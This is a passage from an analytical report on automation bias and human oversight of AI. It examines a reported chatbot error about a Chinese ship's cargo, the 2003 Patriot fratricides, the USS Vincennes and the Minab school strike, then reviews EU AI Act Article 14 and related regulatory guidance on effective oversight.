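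The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond either (The Straits Times, 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*). In China, the state-run *Global Times* quoted analysts but no government official.

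Nobody has explained exactly how the error was discovered. CNN says only that officials looked more closely at the report and the intelligence behind it. The analyst could also have opened the manifest, if that was all it took, but may have had no way of knowing about the error if the discovery depended on information that arrived later.

The actual cargo is also unknown, as are the analyst's question, whether the chatbot was a commercial or government system, and whether it cited its sources. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the chatbot made up its conclusion. That may be right, but the published facts would also fit the chatbot having overstated the significance of a real entry on the manifest, since many pumps, valves and special metals have both nuclear and ordinary uses. An analyst could catch an invented entry by checking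 the manifest, but catching an overstatement would also require knowledge of the goods.

Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the case appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. The evidence for overreliance is fairly strong, because officials found the error by checking, and a check was clearly worthwhile before boarding another nuclear power's ship. Automation bias is harder to establish, because it would mean the analyst let the chatbot replace their own search, and nobody has said how much searching the analyst did.

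The commanders, by contrast, may not have known that AI was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former air force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to tell colleagues how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. The second use of AI probably made this worse by putting a doubtful claim into a format that commanders were used to trusting.

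Commanders probably had hours to check unless the ship was close to port, since a cargo ship travelling at 14 knots covers about 340 nautical miles a day. Lack of time may therefore not have been the main problem. But the military was at war, and TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* mentions reports of growing pressure on analysts to use AI to issue reports faster. According to Schuler, CNN also found that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying information from AI.

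### Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft

People followed wrong output from military computers long before modern chatbots. Patriot, an American air defence system, has software that classifies objects on its radar and can launch missiles at them with little human involvement. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

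The software labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading for the battery. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this label were too broad. The crew had little other evidence. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not easily check what they saw with other units.

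The crew had about a minute to decide, and if the label had been right, waiting could have killed them. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that this way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, whereas most of the aircraft and missiles in the sky were friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If each sortie passed a Patriot radar once, and the software misclassified one in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false warnings alongside nine real ones. Software that correctly classified 99.99% of friendly aircraft could therefore be wrong in nearly a third of its missile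 warnings.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the army. He blamed unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation, and training that drilled crews in routine procedures without teaching them to recognise when the software might be wrong. His explanation fits the board's findings, but it applies more to the army than to the crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew had one minute, and almost nothing they could see in that time contradicted the label. The army had years to find out how often the software misclassified aircraft and to teach its crews what such an error looks like.

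### The USS Vincennes

The paper on the West Point aircraft experiment cites the USS Vincennes as a warning about rejecting a system that is right. On 3 July 1988, this American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but several people in the control room believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

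The other evidence was mixed. The aircraft was flying along a commercial route, and one officer suggested that it might be an airliner. But it had taken off from an airport that the Iranian military also used, and an operator had reported a military identification code. Navy investigators thought this code probably came from another aircraft still on the ground. The airliner also did not answer repeated radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency it could not receive.

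The captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire after hearing of a possible threat, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew also knew the danger of waiting, because Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors the year before on the USS Stark, which had not defended itself in time. The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly.

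Aegis never advised the captain to hold fire, and the crew thought they were acting on its data, so this is not a clear case of algorithm aversion. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen. The correct information was on the ship, but it did not reach the captain in a form that could outweigh crew members calling out that the aircraft was descending.

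The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had doubted their system for a little longer. An order to trust automation less might therefore have helped in Kuwait, but it would not have corrected the Vincennes crew's mistake about the airliner's altitude. That crew needed to look at their system more carefully.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children, according to most reports. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, command software made by Palantir, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Many people therefore suspected that AI was to blame.

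Outdated data is the best-supported explanation. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target's coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a later *Los Angeles Times* report of two central failures: someone had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and the military's systems did not share information with one another.

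Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration. Its headline overstates them, because the officials described several causes and the Pentagon had not released the review. Members of Congress had already demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*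 (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

Officials have suggested that overreliance contributed to the strike, but nobody has shown this publicly. Outdated data does not prove it, since someone working from an old paper list could have chosen the same building. To establish overreliance, investigators would have to show what Maven displayed, who reviewed the target, and whether that person could have opened the analyst's note or a recent satellite image. According to Air Force Times, a central question was whether anyone had verified the target at all. If nobody had, the failure would be missing oversight rather than a reviewer who trusted the software too much.

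The pace of the campaign is also hard to interpret. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, and militaries usually prepare some targets in advance. Reviewing each target for an hour would take about 84 people working one 12-hour shift, or fewer if they started earlier. Unlike the Patriot crew, American commanders could choose when to attack, so any shortage of time for checking resulted at least partly from their own decision.

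### What a case can and cannot show

If CNN's account is accurate, a chatbot's mistake can pass through an analyst, a standard report and a chain of command until armed people prepare to act on it. One case is enough to show that this can happen, so an organisation that circulates AI-assisted reports can already check whether an error could pass through its own work in the same way.

One published case cannot show how often this happens. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had occurred before, but its article gives no number. One published case suggests about two such errors if half of them become public, or about 200 if one in 200 does. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many AI-assisted reports the military produces and how many of them are right.

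A system's error rate may not measure overreliance on it. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets in Gaza. Keating notes evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those mistakes soldiers noticed and stopped.

A case also cannot show what people would have done without AI. In 1993, with no chatbot involved, American officials insisted that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces followed the ship for weeks, but inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found none. The analyst in 2026 might also have reached the wrong conclusion without AI, though perhaps more slowly or with doubts that colleagues could have seen.

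Hindsight makes all these decisions look easier than they were. Anyone who reads about Flight 655 knows that it was an airliner, so the civilian code stands out and the reported military code looks like a mistake. The crew didn't know this and had to weigh both codes. If the aircraft had been a fighter and had attacked, investigators might have criticised the captain for waiting, as they criticised the captain of the Stark. A fairer test would give the same evidence to officers who don't know the outcome, include other cases in which the threat was real, and count how many officers fire in each case.

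Investigators could test the Chinese ship case in the same way by giving the manifest to several analysts, but outsiders cannot because the evidence is classified. Anonymous sources also choose what to reveal, and some may want the military to adopt AI more slowly or more quickly. Reading the analyst's chat log would resolve most of the open questions about what the chatbot claimed and how much the analyst challenged it.

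The known cases are also unrepresentative because false alarms tend to come to light more often than missed threats. In all four, people attacked or prepared to attack something that was not the threat they thought it was. Such mistakes are usually discovered when somebody searches the ship or finds the wreckage. If a chatbot had instead described real nuclear components as farm machinery, no aircraft would have taken off, no official would have re-read the report, and the ship would have delivered its cargo. Anyone who relied only on published incidents would therefore conclude that AI mainly raises false alarms.

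### What might have interrupted each sequence

The safeguards below are inferences from the published accounts. Nobody can rerun these events to find out whether they would have worked.

| Case | Possible safeguard | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Before any aircraft takes off, a second analyst reads the manifest without seeing the first one's conclusion | The manifest may have been ambiguous enough to mislead both |
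| Tornado | The crew must confirm a lone missile warning with another unit before firing | The battery had poor communications, and a real missile could have hit it during the call |
| USS Vincennes | The main display shows whether each aircraft is climbing or descending | A crew that expected an attack might have ignored it |
| Minab | The software blocks any target with old imagery until someone has examined a new picture | A hurried reviewer might approve the picture without studying it |

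In the ship incident, the second analyst would have needed to work from the original evidence. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Feng (2026) reports that Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. But the chatbot had already combined several kinds of intelligence, so an analyst who saw them all listed in its answer could easily have mistaken one faulty interpretation for agreement between independent sources.

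The Patriot and Vincennes crews had too little time for a second review, so most safeguards had to be in place before the aircraft appeared. Patriot crews could have practised with friendly aircraft that the software mislabelled. They would have needed to practise with more than one kind of error, because the software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. On the Vincennes, a radio that received civilian air traffic control might have let the crew hear the airliner's pilots talking to controllers.

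After the Minab strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to Keating. This could catch a contradiction between two records that the software can read. It would not help if both records were out of date, or if the analyst's note was in a system not connected to Maven.

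## What regulators require of human overseers

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the power to hold fire but too little information to use it well. European officials want human overseers to have information, training and an awareness of automation bias as well as the power to intervene. Some of these demands are much better supported by evidence than others.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

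Most obligations in the European Union's AI Act concern AI systems classed as high-risk. The Act's *Article 14* requires companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. On the same terms, overseers must be able to "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on such output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

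Article 26 separately requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe Article 14 is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

These duties do not apply yet. Many were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency dispatch and the water supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

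Some systems may remain exempt for longer. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules cover a system in use before the relevant date only if it changes after that date. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) specify that this must be a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change. A private company could therefore buy an assistant in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying, although replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change.

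### Tools that probably fall outside

The draft guidelines are not binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues expect them to influence regulators (*AI Act Update*, 2026). The European Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026). The table shows how the draft treats some tools like those used in safety, security and emergency work, with examples from the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, *Essential Services* and *Law Enforcement*.

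| Tool | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity monitoring of an electricity grid | No | It works separately from the systems that control the grid |
| Warnings of possible power cuts | No | They are one precaution among several, and an operator decides what to do |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | It supports critical functions |
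| Ranking emergency calls by urgency | Yes | It affects who gets help first |
| General forecasts of floods and wildfires | No | They do not decide where to send emergency services |
| Interpreting weather risks to help position fire crews in advance | Exempt | Analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the result |
| Judging how reliable a police informant is | Yes | It evaluates evidence |

Most AI tools in security operations centres would probably fall outside Article 14. A language model that writes a hazard analysis for a care robot would probably also fall outside it, because the model is not part of the robot, though the draft's general principles do not cover this case. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which excludes most intelligence analysis.

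The water utility's assistant is harder to classify. Water supply is on the list, and the Commission counts an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk. But the utility could argue that its assistant only helps the operator decide. The Commission's examples don't settle this, since they treat anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical grid functions but not when it "enriches" an operator's decisions.

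The Commission also overlooks omission errors in its reasoning about power cuts. It correctly points out that a false warning does not cause a power cut. But when the system fails to give a warning, operators who have learned to rely on it may miss a fault they would once have found. The Commission answers that the grid has other safeguards, but whether these are enough depends on whether people still use them.

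The rules could cover general-purpose chatbots. Under the draft guidelines, a chatbot counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. An organisation can also take on a provider's duties by giving a general tool a high-risk purpose. An ambulance service could do this by setting up a chatbot to rank emergency calls.

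### Influence without control

The exemption for tools that prepare a human decision is based on the assumption that a person will actually make that decision. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this assumption because people may rely too much on a system that is only meant to support them. Providers assess for themselves whether an exemption applies. If it does, Article 14's safeguards against automation bias do not apply, so providers can avoid the legal duty to make human review effective on the grounds that a human will review the output.

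The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the same problem in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper describes twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including the belief that a decision is not automated as long as a person makes the final choice. In Durham, England, for example, police officers had the final say on what to do with suspects but often followed an algorithm's estimate of the risk of reoffending. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were acting on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. This is almost the opposite of the Commission's approach to preparatory tools, but the EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation.

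*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives another reason to take such tools seriously. It is advice to the regulator rather than a set of rules. It proposes four levels of autonomy, which the examples in the table apply to the water utility.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
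|---|---|---|
| Information | Gives operators information for their decisions | Lists the night's events |
| Advice | Suggests an action that a person must accept | Recommends inspecting the sensor in the morning |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within fixed limits | Adjusts the chlorine dose by up to 5% |
| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out complex actions across several systems | Runs the treatment works |

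Adelard warns that even an AI at the lowest level can leave out critical information, which people may find much harder to notice than a false statement. The levels describe what a system is allowed to do, but a system with no control over the plant can still determine what the operator decides.

Adelard identifies three main factors that affect how much oversight a system needs and how well people can provide it: how critical the AI's function is, how much autonomy it has, and how far its interface lets operators investigate its behaviour. If people cannot adequately control a highly autonomous system, the organisation may have to reduce the system's autonomy. For most nuclear uses, Adelard considers it most realistic for a person to mediate all or key decisions, but notes that this may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data. A security centre with thousands of alerts has this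 problem.

### What supports each demand

The official demands fall into five groups.

| Demand | What officials want | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Overseers know that people tend to rely too much on AI | Experiments suggest that warnings alone do little |
| Information | Overseers can interpret outputs and investigate them | People need the underlying evidence, but explanations often fail |
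| Competence | Overseers have the right training and knowledge | Practice with failures helps against the kind practised, while most other skills on official lists lack a direct test |
| Authority | Overseers can override or stop the system | Cases show that formal power can be useless in practice |
| Testing | Organisations check whether oversight works | Planted errors can measure attention, but their effect on it is less certain |

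Awareness is the only requirement in Article 14 that names a psychological bias, yet it has the weakest support. In Bono's phishing trial, nearly half of the analysts missed an attack despite an accurate warning about the agent's error rate. The trial gives regulators good reason to doubt that a warning in the user manual is sufficient.

Awareness is also difficult to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it is a state of mind and that a single decision rarely proves bias. Proving bias also requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided. In one of their examples, a provider considers a hiring system unfair if it selects women at less than 80% of the rate for men. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, a ratio of 75%. An overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not simply adopt the provider's threshold.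 With such small numbers, inviting one more woman would raise the ratio to 100%.

An investigator could still establish overreliance from records showing a missed check, for example that the water operator never opened an access log. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in decision timestamps. They expect expert testimony to be the most practical form of proof for now.

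Article 14 does not mention algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to reject too much good output. This would harm the organisations that use the systems and the people who needed the right decision. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk to keep decisions in human hands, a value judgement that experiments cannot settle.

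### Information, skill and the power to say no

Officials disagree about how useful AI explanations are. The EDPS recommends explanations and confidence scores, but warns that simple explanations and convincing ones can both increase overreliance. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy fell when the AI gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

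Adelard is more sceptical, arguing that current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced an output and warning against treating a model's confidence score as a probability. It recommends keeping logs and letting users trace results back to the data and return the system to a trusted state. This advice suits work without clear answers because an analyst can check a claim against a log even when nobody can verify the conclusion.

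The EDPS also recommends training people on examples of the system's failures. It cites Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft experiment as evidence that exposure to failures can reduce automation bias. The exposure helped students only with the kind of failure they had practised with, so a rule based on the experiment would need to specify which failures the training must cover.

Adelard's list of skills is much broader, covering digital, computational, linguistic and ethical literacy as well as knowledge of AI, data and nuclear work. Adelard says that operators should in a sense be able to perform the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. This is plausible, since a reviewer who cannot do a hazard analysis will struggle to notice what an AI left out. But Adelard notes that organisations may adopt AI partly so that they can employ less skilled staff, which would conflict directly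 with this requirement. It also lists operator competences as a topic for further research.

The EDPS says overseers need criteria for judging whether a decision is good when a task has no clear right answer. For example, a safety team could require a reviewer to trace each hazard to its evidence and search separately for missing hazards. Such criteria would make the reviewer's job clearer, but someone would still need to test whether they improve the result.

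The evidence about overseers' authority comes mostly from individual cases. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to decide how much support to give jobseekers. According to the EDPS, advisers could formally override it but had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Staff in Australia's "Robodebt" scheme were supposed to check automated demands for welfare repayments, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more notices. Neither case shows how many more errors staff would have caught with real authority, but staff clearly cannot correct an output they are not allowed to reject.

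Authority alone may also not be enough. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. An overseer with the power to object may not want to use it if the employer wants a different answer.

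### Testing whether oversight works

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly require anyone to count the errors that overseers catch. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers should nevertheless have to assess whether their measures work, because the article requires effective oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants standard metrics, and suggests audits, sampling, independent second judgements and tests modelled on the images of fictional weapons that airports show to luggage screeners. It says these images keep screeners vigilant, a claim the airport studies did not test.

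One of the EDPS's examples shows why an agreement rate is not enough to judge human oversight. An audit found that Spanish police followed the VioGén system's assessments of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. The rate would be the same whether the system was right 95% of the time and officers rejected only its mistakes, or officers rejected 5% of its assessments at random and so caught only about one in twenty mistakes. An auditor would need cases with known errors to tell which had happened.

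### The case for flexible wording

Article 14 covers systems as different as emergency call sorting and exam grading, so a detailed rule could suit one and harm another. A two-minute pause before accepting an output might help a safety engineer but delay an ambulance. Article 14 therefore requires oversight to match each system's risks, autonomy and context. Laux and Ruschemeier agree that the right measures depend on the case. They also suggest that the weak wording on automation bias may reflect unsettled science, and that a law prescribing one remedy could soon be outdated.

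Critics object that vague duties are easy to meet on paper. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will just tell overseers that automation bias exists. Responsibility is also split awkwardly, because the provider has the explicit duty to enable awareness of this bias, while the organisation using the system controls workload, staffing and most training. The EDPS warns that obligations that lack detail can weaken safeguards and that oversight can become a formality.

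The Act's one specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical characteristics. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply to police, border and asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It leaves open whether the second person may see the first person's answer before deciding, which could determine how much the second check adds.

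Laux and Ruschemeier propose technical standards that refer to the latest research, so that the required measures could change without a new law. They say the standards could include a checklist of the causes of automation bias and remedies for it. They suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement for this bias, but expect little support for requiring such a costly test for every high-risk system.

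A regulator could reduce the cost by requiring results rather than particular measures. A provider could plant 100 errors in realistic cases, give them to typical users, and publish how many errors the users missed and how many good outputs they rejected. If users missed 20 of the errors, the true miss rate would probably be between about 12% and 28%, assuming that the errors were independent and typical. One such test might be affordable if hundreds of customers shared the cost. But a test in the provider's office would not show how operators respond to the fortieth alarm on a stormy night, so the water utility would also need a smaller test on its own shifts.
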